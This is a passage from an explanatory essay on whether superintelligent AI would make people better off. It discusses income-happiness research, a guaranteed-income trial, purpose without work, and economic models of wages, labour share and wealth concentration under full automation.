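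Under the same formula, gains to poor people are very valuable. For someone living on a tenth of the present average, *u* is 1 − 10 = −9. Raising that person to the average adds 9 units, while giving an average person unlimited goods adds only 1. If the true curve is anything like this, whether growth reaches the poorest matters much more than how rich everyone else becomes.

### Ways round the limit

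The ceiling applies to the goods a person has in a year, not to the number of years. To compare the two, we add a constant, *v*, for the value of a year of life at present consumption, so that *u* = *v* + 1 − 1/*c*. A 75-year life is now worth 75*v*. Unlimited goods would raise that to 75(*v* + 1), while doubling the lifespan would raise it to 150*v*, which is more if *v* is greater than 1.

At half of present consumption, *u* = *v* − 1, so *v* is greater than 1 if life on half one's present consumption would still be worth living. Most people in rich countries would surely say that it would. On this formula, they should prefer a second lifetime at their current standard of living to unlimited goods in the one they have. This assumes that the extra years are healthy and as good as the earlier ones. People might eventually get bored, and then years would have diminishing returns too, but it's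 hard to believe that most people would be bored at 80.

New kinds of goods, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which even a billionaire can't buy today, offer another way out. In principle, statistics on real consumption should count such an invention as a large increase in *c*, but they measure these gains badly because nobody can observe what people would have paid for a drug before it existed. A superintelligence might invent many things that people would value as highly as antibiotics, or it might mostly invent slightly better versions of things they already have.

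The last possibility is to change the mind that enjoys the goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that the best experiences seem to be far better than ordinary ones. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he would have made the trade. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If human brains can occasionally reach such states, altered brains might reach them more often, or reach better ones.

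Completely new minds might have even better lives. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience, including "super-beneficiaries" with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. Most doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. Even if they did, this would not make anyone alive today better off. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so on that view creating such minds is no substitute for improving human lives.

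### Whether richer people and countries are happier

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer without reporting any clear rise in their satisfaction with life, even though richer people within a country tend to be happier. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. One of the two main explanations researchers have proposed is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so nobody gains when everyone's income rises together. The other is that people get used to a higher standard of living.

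Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 and 2013 that the paradox disappears with better data. They found that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income across individuals, across countries, and within a country over time, with no income at which it stops rising. Easterlin still disagreed, and he and Kelsey O'Connor studied ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and found no statistically significant link between long-run growth and changes in happiness. They concluded that the generosity of welfare states explained the trends in happiness much better than growth did.

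Some of the disagreement is about time spans. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) cites other researchers' findings that growth and wellbeing move together closely in the short term but less so over longer periods. People feel worse in a recession and better in the recovery, which can create a correlation even if decades of growth do little for wellbeing. The long-term relationship is the one that matters for superintelligence, and there is the least data on it.

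Fors Connolly and his co-authors used surveys of about 178,000 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. They measured life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and emotional wellbeing by how often people had felt happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed in the past week. Countries with twice the GDP per person scored 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction and 0.61 higher on emotional wellbeing. Changes within countries over time gave similar figures. But the study can't establish that income caused the differences, and within countries, each further doubling of GDP came with a smaller gain in emotional wellbeing. In Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, the correlation over time was near zero or negative.

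These figures also can't hold for very large increases in income. At the same rate, a tenfold rise in GDP would add about 3.1 points of life satisfaction, which would take a country that now averages 7.5 past the top of the scale. Either the curve would have to flatten, or people would have to use the scale differently.

The best-known claim that emotional wellbeing stops rising with income came from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who reported in 2010 that it plateaus at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) used 1.7 million reports that Killingsworth had collected from 33,391 employed Americans, who recorded how they felt when prompted by phone at random moments.

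They found that both had been partly right. Average happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000. But among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, it more or less stops rising at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it seems to rise faster above that level. Kahneman and Deaton had relied on yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. Most people with good incomes said yes, so the questions could separate the unhappy from everyone else but not the fairly happy from the very happy.

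The average therefore looks more like ln *c* than 1 − 1/*c*, at least over the range of American incomes. Under the second formula, half of all the possible gain above $15,000 would come by $30,000, which is far from what the data show. This isn't conclusive, because nobody knows whether a point at the top of a happiness scale represents as much wellbeing as a point at the bottom.

All of these effects are small, however. The median person in a household on $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person on $15,000. That income difference is just over four doublings, which works out to about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, making everyone a hundred times richer would add about eight points. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on people's feelings as a weekend, and less than a third of the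 effect of a headache.

The gap between European countries is about five times as large, at 6.1 points out of 100 for each doubling. The surveys measure feelings differently, which may explain some of the difference. But rich countries also tend to have lower unemployment, better hospitals and more trust between strangers, and the European gap shrinks after adjusting for trust. A country that becomes rich because a few data centres produce everything might not gain these other advantages.

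Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery remaining at incomes above $100,000 comes from causes like bereavement, heartbreak and clinical depression, which a higher income doesn't relieve. If so, the medical advances that optimists predict are more promising for the unhappiest people than the economic ones. A cure for depression, which Amodei expects, could help them more than any amount of economic growth.

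### A trial of $1,000 a month

All this evidence compares people or countries that differ in many ways besides income. A randomized trial avoids this problem, and OpenResearch ran one of the largest such trials of cash in a rich country. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how two charities recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Household income before the trial averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent. Of the participants, 96 per cent answered the final survey.

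In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives and had better moods than the control group. By the second year the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though this could easily be chance. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress, psychological distress and the ability to afford food. Physical health did not improve, although recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care.

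This looks like people getting used to money, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Eva Vivalt, one of the economists who ran the trial, considers that a very strong explanation, but in *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard* she lists several others. Recipients may have expected the money to change their lives more than it did. Some bought cars or moved house and then faced bills they hadn't planned for. Incomes rose in both groups, so $1,000 was a smaller boost by the third year. The trial began in November 2020, when the pandemic may have made cash unusually helpful. Recipients may also have been worrying because they knew the payments would soon stop.

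The last possibility matters most for an AI-funded future, in which the money might keep coming. Vivalt and her co-authors cite a study of lottery winners by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) that found lasting gains in wellbeing, and a big prize can provide security for life. Smaller sums seem to do less. In *How effective is more money*, Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues randomly assigned 5,243 Americans in poverty to receive a one-time payment of $500, one of $2,000, or nothing. They found no improvement in psychological wellbeing over the next fifteen weeks.

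A lasting effect could also have been too small for the trial to detect. A 40 per cent rise in income is about half a doubling, which on Killingsworth's data would be worth only 0.6 points out of 100. The trial does count against the idea that moderately more money makes poor people in a rich country dramatically happier for years.

Whether the recipients were really no better off depends on what wellbeing is. Hedonists think it consists of good and bad experiences, so they should find the results disappointing. Others think it consists of getting what one wants. Nobody turned the money down, and recipients used it to buy more and work less, so on that view they clearly gained. A third group holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys them. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* quotes a father who used to work twelve-hour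 shifts and could now go to his children's school events. Mood surveys might not measure that kind of benefit.

### Goods that abundance can't multiply

Some goods are valuable because other people have less of them. Economists call these positional goods, and status is the clearest example, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything. Well-placed land is similar. If a hundred families want the ten houses on a bay, and AI makes every family ten times as rich, they will bid up the price roughly tenfold, and the same ten families will probably end up living there.

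The utility formula can include this. Suppose that a share *s* of what people get from consumption depends on how it compares with the average, *c̄*:

*u* = (1 − *s*) ln *c* + *s* ln(*c*/*c̄*)

A person whose consumption doubles while everyone else's stays the same gains the full ln 2. If everyone's consumption doubles, *c*/*c̄* doesn't change, and each person gains only (1 − *s*) ln 2. If *s* is one half, general growth brings half the gain that comparing rich and poor people would suggest. If *s* is 1, it brings no gain, which is the strongest form of the Easterlin paradox.

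Nobody has a reliable estimate of *s*, and it may differ between feelings. *Income and Well-Being* reports that relative and absolute income both reduce negative emotions, but that only relative income increases positive ones. If so, general growth can relieve distress but not bring much joy. But comparison can't explain why the gains faded in the OpenResearch trial, because recipients became richer than similar people around them and stayed richer for three years.

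AI could loosen some of these limits. Railways created more well-located land by bringing it within an hour of the city, and better transport or virtual offices could do so again. People can also compete for different kinds of status. A town has only one richest resident, but it can also have a best baker, goalkeeper and singer. But if AI makes food and manufactured goods almost free, people will have more money to bid for the things that remain scarce, and much of their gain will go to landowners.

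### Life without a job

Most people would lose more than income if machines did all the work. Studies have repeatedly found that people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with life, and that the lost income explains only part of the drop. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, who followed the same Germans over several years, concluded that the non-financial losses reduced satisfaction more than the lost income did. Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied the Austrian village of Marienthal in the 1930s after its factory closed, later argued that a job also gives people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a social position and a reason to be active.

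It isn't clear how far this would apply if nobody needed a job. Unemployed people today live among others who work and who often expect them to work too. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one anymore. Unemployment also seems to hurt people less where many others are unemployed. So a good part of the harm may come from failing to meet a social norm, and that norm could disappear along with the jobs.

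People would have to replace the other things on Jahoda's list themselves. Retired people already have to find their own routines and company, but decades of work have given them friends, skills and a sense of having contributed. Nobody knows how people would fare if they had never worked and never expected to. Families with inherited wealth offer only a little evidence, since they have always been a small group with other people working for them.

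The OpenResearch trial is a little more informative about what people choose when they can afford to work less. Recipients worked one or two hours less a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues infer that people highly value time away from work, which suggests that many of their jobs did not give them much meaning. But OpenResearch reports that recipients also came to see work as more important for individuals and society. People can want shorter hours and still dread a life in which their work is worthless.

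### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and share what it produces, then asks what they would do all day. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains in its *Book Review* that most earlier utopias were "shallow", meaning that they still had scarcity and illness but distributed goods more fairly and looked after the sick. Bostrom's utopia has no practical problems left to solve.

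Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumentality". It goes beyond losing one's job. People without jobs can still cook, exercise, study and bring up children, but much of the point of these activities lies in their results. If a machine cooks better, a pill keeps people fit, an implant teaches them Greek and a robot is a wiser and more patient parent, these efforts are unnecessary too. Bostrom also thinks that human nature would become entirely malleable, so people who felt bored or useless could adjust their brains to stop feeling that way.

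A hedonist might be satisfied with this world, since everyone would feel wonderful, but Bostrom takes the worry more seriously and offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The first two are pleasure and richer experience. The Independent gives the example of enhanced minds that could appreciate quantum physics or natural beauty in ways nobody can now. The third is doing things for their own sake, and the fourth is adopting an artificial purpose, as climbers do when they decide to go up Everest on foot. The fifth is ties to other people and their traditions. A handmade gift from a friend, for example, means something that a better machine-made object would not. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes a related suggestion of Bostrom's, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend asks for something that only you can personally provide.

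Chess supports him. Computers have been better than the best humans since the late 1990s, yet huge numbers of people still play, study and watch the game, and they don't seem to feel that the machines have made it pointless. But chess never had a practical use for machines to take over. A surgeon who wants to save lives can't get the same satisfaction from pretending to save them in a game, so a society of hobbies might suit chess players much better than surgeons.

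Critics have complained that Bostrom leaves the question open in his book. One reviewer, quoted in the blog post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, says he surveys possible answers more than he attempts specific predictions. Arena Magazine objects that he considers only how humans would fare, even though any humans who lived to see such a world would have changed beyond recognition.

Bostrom's problem is real, but it is preferable to the problems people have now. Hundreds of millions of people do dull or dangerous work because they need the money, and many others are too ill to do anything they value. Even if a solved world deprived some people of the deepest kind of purpose, that loss would have to be very large to outweigh the end of such work and illness. The harder cases would come during the transition, when machines had taken some people's work but not others', and people were still expected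 to earn a living.

### How far a good future could fall short

Other philosophers worry that a rich and happy world could be missing something enormous without anyone noticing. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes Surviving, the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless, from Flourishing, how good the future is if humanity avoids one. MacAskill argues that work on each deserves about equal priority, because Flourishing has more value at stake and fewer people working on it, but is probably harder to make progress on.

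Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future, one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of the possibilities, at 1. They use gambles to define the values in between. A future scores below 0.5 if an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5.

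Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They think this world could easily score far below 0.5, even though most people would assume it was close to ideal. Its people could still be making a serious moral mistake. They might own digital beings that deserve rights, for example. They might pursue bliss when autonomy and achievement matter more, or the other way round. Or they might leave empty billions of galaxies that could have held flourishing lives.

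To illustrate how one mistake could ruin so much, they treat value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A world that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74, but the product is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. If five factors vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. People's lives today seem to work a little like this. Someone with a loving family, a good income and interesting work can still have a bad life because of chronic pain.

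This result depends on the assumptions. If the factors add up instead, so that success in one can make up for failure in another, the average future scores 0.5. The factors also may not be independent, since a society wise enough to get freedom and happiness right might be more likely to treat digital minds well. The model also has no negative numbers, so it can't represent a future worse than extinction. Allowing for such futures could make preventing misery more urgent than pursuing the ideal.

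Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on the product. On views where value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But such views also imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They acknowledge that this can seem fanatical. Many people would treat it as a good reason to reject such views. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider views on which value has an upper limit, and argue that most of these are nearly as demanding. One reason is that, if good and bad things count separately, even a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil a future whose good things have already reached the limit.

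To judge whether superintelligence would make life better, however, we should compare the future with the present rather than with the best feasible future. A world that scores one 20-billionth on this scale could still be much better than ours for everyone in it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse grants that it would be a mistake to think of such worlds as barren or hollow. On a person-affecting view, empty galaxies are no loss to anybody. It is also uncertain whether anyone can do much about the shortfall now. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, describes the work as exploratory and says that its tractability is still unclear.

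The argument is harder to dismiss when the mistake harms others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and think that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. None of Kurzweil's graphs would show this. The same problem could arise on a larger scale with digital minds. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median estimate was that digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of the first one's creation. The experts expected the public to underestimate that capacity, and disagreed about whether the minds' lives would be good or bad. If those lives were bad enough, the world as a whole could get worse even if every human life got better.

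## Who is paid when machines do the work

Growth raises most people's living standards only if it raises their incomes. Most people live on what they earn by working, so they could lose out badly if machines did the same work for less, even in an economy growing by 20 per cent a year. The outcome depends on whether machines make human work more valuable or replace it.

### How workers and owners divide income

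The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive, mostly as wages. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent for most of their history. (Philip Trammell is an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he often interviews AI researchers.)

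In a competitive market, employers pay a worker roughly the value of what one more worker adds to output, and they pay for machines on the same basis. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers: people have only two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. This is how the savings of the rich have helped to raise other people's wages.

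The effect on the two shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between capital and labour. If σ is constant, then

(capital income)/(labour income) = *b*(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the number of workers and *b* a constant. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and the number of machines per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to 20 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to 41 per cent.

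The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital has long been a good substitute for labour, so inequality tends to grow as the rich accumulate capital. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not replace labour easily, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests labour was the scarce input. But they think Piketty will probably be right about the future, because sufficiently good robots can work without people.

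### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two ways AI could increase inequality. Innovators earn more than their inventions cost them, and inventions change what different kinds of work and property are worth. An extra machine that does a person's job competes with human workers and lowers their wages. It also makes existing factories and offices more productive, so in the short run income shifts from workers to the owners of that property.

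In the long run, companies can build more machine workers whenever it is profitable, so the machines stop being scarce too. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gains to go to the owners of things that nobody can manufacture, such as land. Wages could meanwhile fall below the cost of living, and workers would then need government support to survive.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when wages would fall. They break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold, which rises as technology improves. Production needs all the tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another.

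At first, automation raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do limit how much the economy can produce. But as machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the ones that remain. The turning point comes when machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks, where *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the amount of capital, measured in units that each match one worker. Beyond that point, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some have to take work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what one unit of capital earns.

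To illustrate, suppose there are nine machines per worker and σ between tasks is 0.5. The turning point is then at 90 per cent. Solving the model gives these figures, with output and wages both set to 1 in an economy where machines can't do anything:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
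| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In the table, wages more than quadruple as automation increases, then fall all the way back. As automation goes from 70 to 90 per cent of tasks, output rises by 44 per cent while wages fall by 77 per cent. The wage gains in the first half of the table are therefore not enough to conclude that automation is good for workers.

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In reality people would build more of them, which would make workers scarce again and postpone the fall. With 99 machines per worker, the turning point would be at 99 per cent. Korinek and Suh therefore describe the path of wages as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulate four versions of it:

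- **Business as usual.** Automation continues at its past pace and never reaches every task. Output and wages both keep rising, about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century.
- **Baseline AGI.** Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth is much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- **Aggressive AGI.** The same happens within five years, with growth about ten times as fast as usual.
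- **A burst of automation.** AI quickly takes over a large block of work, perhaps most office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make human work scarce again.

The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about when AGI might arrive. They are inputs to the simulations, so the results are not evidence for them. The simulations do show that the outcome depends heavily on whether some tasks remain beyond machines, which was also the main point of disagreement over growth. Looking only at the long run would miss the harm in the fourth scenario, where a worker who is 50 when wages collapse may not live to see them recover.

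Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills. In that version, a shrinking group of superstars, who do what machines still can't, earn more and more while most people's work loses its value. Average wages could look healthy for some time while this happened.

### A wage set by the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks where wages would settle. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality, and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary.

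In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work stays with people because it isn't worth the computing power it would take to automate. For both kinds of work, the wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If $15 of computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no firm will pay a bookkeeper $16 for that hour.

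For people who compete directly with machines, the wage settles at

*W* = *A* × CEU

where CEU, the worker's "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace them in the most demanding work they can do, and *A* is what one unit of computing power adds to output. Both end up constant, so wages stop growing. Output continues to grow with the supply of computing power, and the labour share tends to zero.

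This could take more than a decade. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On the lower estimate for the brain, the computers match only 100,000 people. Their combined power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion, and even then labour's share of income could be as high as a half. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for the computing that runs AI models, this would take about twelve years, or seventeen on the higher estimate for the brain. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

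A labour share near zero doesn't necessarily mean low wages. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as in an economy without any automation. Suppose a group of workers set up a zone without AI, where they produced things the old way and earned their old wages. If they earned less outside the zone, moving them into it would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently.

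The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and its members would have to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the harm to workers would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares wages with those in an economy without automation, and nobody lives in one today. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" for this reason in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. In the table above, wages at full automation are no lower than with no automation, as Restrepo's theorem requires, but they are less than a quarter of what they were at 70 per cent automation. The theorem also applies only to workers as a group, so some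 could lose even if the group gained.

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could be slow, because a machine that can do a job may still cost far more than a person. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which estimates that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust smoothly if automation is limited by computing power. If the obstacle is software, a single breakthrough could suddenly cut the pay of a whole occupation.

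The best hope for wages in the long run may be work that people want other people to do. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses a "relational sector", in which customers pay partly for a human's involvement. If people kept spending a tenth of their income on such services no matter how rich they became, workers would receive about a tenth of national income, and total wages would grow as fast as the economy.

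Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth so much. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. They surely wouldn't, but medicine suits his argument because patients mainly want to get well. Thompson and colleagues, like Jones and Tonetti, point instead to professional sport. Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. It's hard to imagine billions of people making a living as athletes and priests, but there could be far more carers, teachers, waiters and musicians.

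### Whether wealth ranks would freeze

If wages became a trivial part of income, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that those who held significant capital when AI replaced labour would keep a permanent advantage, in what they could achieve as well as in income. Talent is hard to buy today because talented people are rare, hard to recognize and often committed to their own projects. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX easily beat it. But anyone with enough chips could copy an AI that does the work of a researcher or engineer. An outsider with a brilliant idea would then have no edge over an investor who could run hundreds of AI-managed start-ups at once.

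To see what freezing would mean, suppose one family has 100 units of wealth and another has 1, and both fortunes grow by 30 per cent a year. After ten years they have about 1,379 and 13.8. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but the gap has grown from 99 to about 1,365. The poorer family is almost fourteen times as rich as before, which would make a huge difference to its life, but it can't catch up by working. A family that started with nothing still has nothing, and according to Trammell and Patel about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

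Trammell and Patel expect the ratio to grow as well. They say inequality would stabilise only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. The last two conditions are unlikely to hold. If both families earn a 30 per cent return, but the family with 100 spends a tenth of it and the family with 1 has to spend half, the richer family's wealth grows by 27 per cent a year and the poorer family's by 15 per cent. After ten years the ratio is about 270 to 1.

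Returns differ because rich investors can buy into companies that the public can't. These private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. The poorer half of Americans also hold about half their wealth in housing, which isn't used to build or run AI. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of households owned 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half owned 1 per cent.

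Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and every kind of asset did equally well, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel think it could be about 0.95, given who owns the assets that would gain most. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

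The mechanism is sound if machines fully replace people, but it is easy to read too much into the word "permanent", because fortunes would still depend on which assets turned out to be scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument implies that the gains could pass from the owners of AI companies to the owners of land or minerals, who may be different people. That would change who is richest, but it wouldn't help anyone who owned none of these assets.

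Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, lists several reasons to doubt that wealth ranks would become permanent. AI might kill everyone, or superintelligence might make today's property rights meaningless. He thinks it pretty likely that governments would tax the rich heavily once voters faced the prospect of immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Large families might split up fortunes. People might also settle other planets and divide property there from scratch, since the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and there are only about 3,000 billionaires.

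Alexander puts little weight on large families as a way of breaking up fortunes, since some of the rich would keep theirs whole. He also says that dividing fortunes among heirs shrinks them more slowly when returns are high. That is true if we compare heirs with people who live on wages. But if everybody lives on capital and earns the same return, the return doesn't affect the ratio between rich and poor. If rich families had four children each and poor families two, a ratio of 100 to 1 in wealth per person would halve every generation, and the gap would close in about seven generations. But generations may be very long if people stop ageing.

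The assumption about property is perhaps the most fragile. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies to Trammell and Patel. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he sees a contradiction in supposing that AI comes to dominate everything while property law stays the same. His objection has some force, because courts and police have to enforce shareholders' claims, and it would be surprising if share ownership stayed the same while everything else changed. But property law could also change in favour of the people who control the AI, so its instability shouldn't reassure everyone else much.

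Thompson also points to farming, where machines displaced most workers and people found new kinds of valuable work. This example is good evidence that automation doesn't always leave people idle, but it doesn't address the question Trammell and Patel ask, which is what would happen if machines could do the new work too.

The economist Tom Holden objected that governments could keep people's spending fairly equal by taxing consumption, without breaking up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel accept this, but reply that such a tax would slow growth in much the same way as redistributing capital. Trammell also suspects that new kinds of goods that machines can't yet make well might keep appearing, which would slow the growth that comes from accumulating capital. He and Patel agree that labour's share of income could even rise if people remain a bottleneck for some important goods.

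### What competition does for buyers

Markets can also spread the gains through prices, even to people who own nothing. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drawing up a will from $500 to $5. The first firm to use it might charge $400 and keep most of the saving. Then rivals with similar software undercut it, and the price falls towards $5, so customers get nearly all of the $495 saving.

In a 2004 paper on what he called Schumpeterian profits, the economist William Nordhaus used American data from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value they created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 per cent at first, and that their extra profits then shrink by about 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up. If that held for superintelligence, it would be the best market-based reason to expect the benefits to spread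 widely.

Nordhaus's figure might hold for AI. The cost of running AI models has fallen steeply, and buyers wouldn't have benefited so quickly if each developer had a secure monopoly. But the figure is an average over thousands of innovations in an economy where rivals could usually catch up, and only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable AI. If their systems also did most of the research, a leader might improve faster than anyone could copy it, in which case its profits wouldn't shrink by 20 per cent a year. Even a 2 per cent share could make a few people extraordinarily powerful. If AI created $100 trillion of value a year, roughly the size of the world economy today, that share would be $2 trillion.

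A more basic problem is that Nordhaus measured the extra profit from innovating, but owners of capital earn a return whether or not they innovate. In a perfectly competitive market for robot labour, no robot company would make unusual profits, and innovators might keep almost nothing. Yet all the money customers spent on robot labour would still go to the owners of robots and materials, and none to workers. Trammell and Patel also cite Nordhaus, and note that most of the growth from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, but they see no conflict between this and an extreme concentration of income.

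Lower prices protect people who still have some income. If someone's pay halves while prices fall by 90 per cent, they can buy five times as much as before. But someone whose pay falls to zero can't buy anything, however cheap it is. Competition also won't lower the price of land, so someone with a small income could still be unable to afford rent.

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating workers would bring the economy closer to what an ideal market would have done. If everyone had been able to buy perfect insurance before knowing whether they would be a worker or an innovator, the winners from AI would owe compensation to the losers, and everybody would gain. Such insurance isn't available in practice because nobody can write a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and by the time the risk is clear the premium is high.

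### The test case of industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known case of new technology raising output long before it raised wages. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 per cent. Wages therefore fell by nearly a quarter relative to output per worker. Allen called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

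Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists saved and invested much of those profits, and in time the additional machines made workers more valuable. This is much like Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, in which wages recover after capital catches up.

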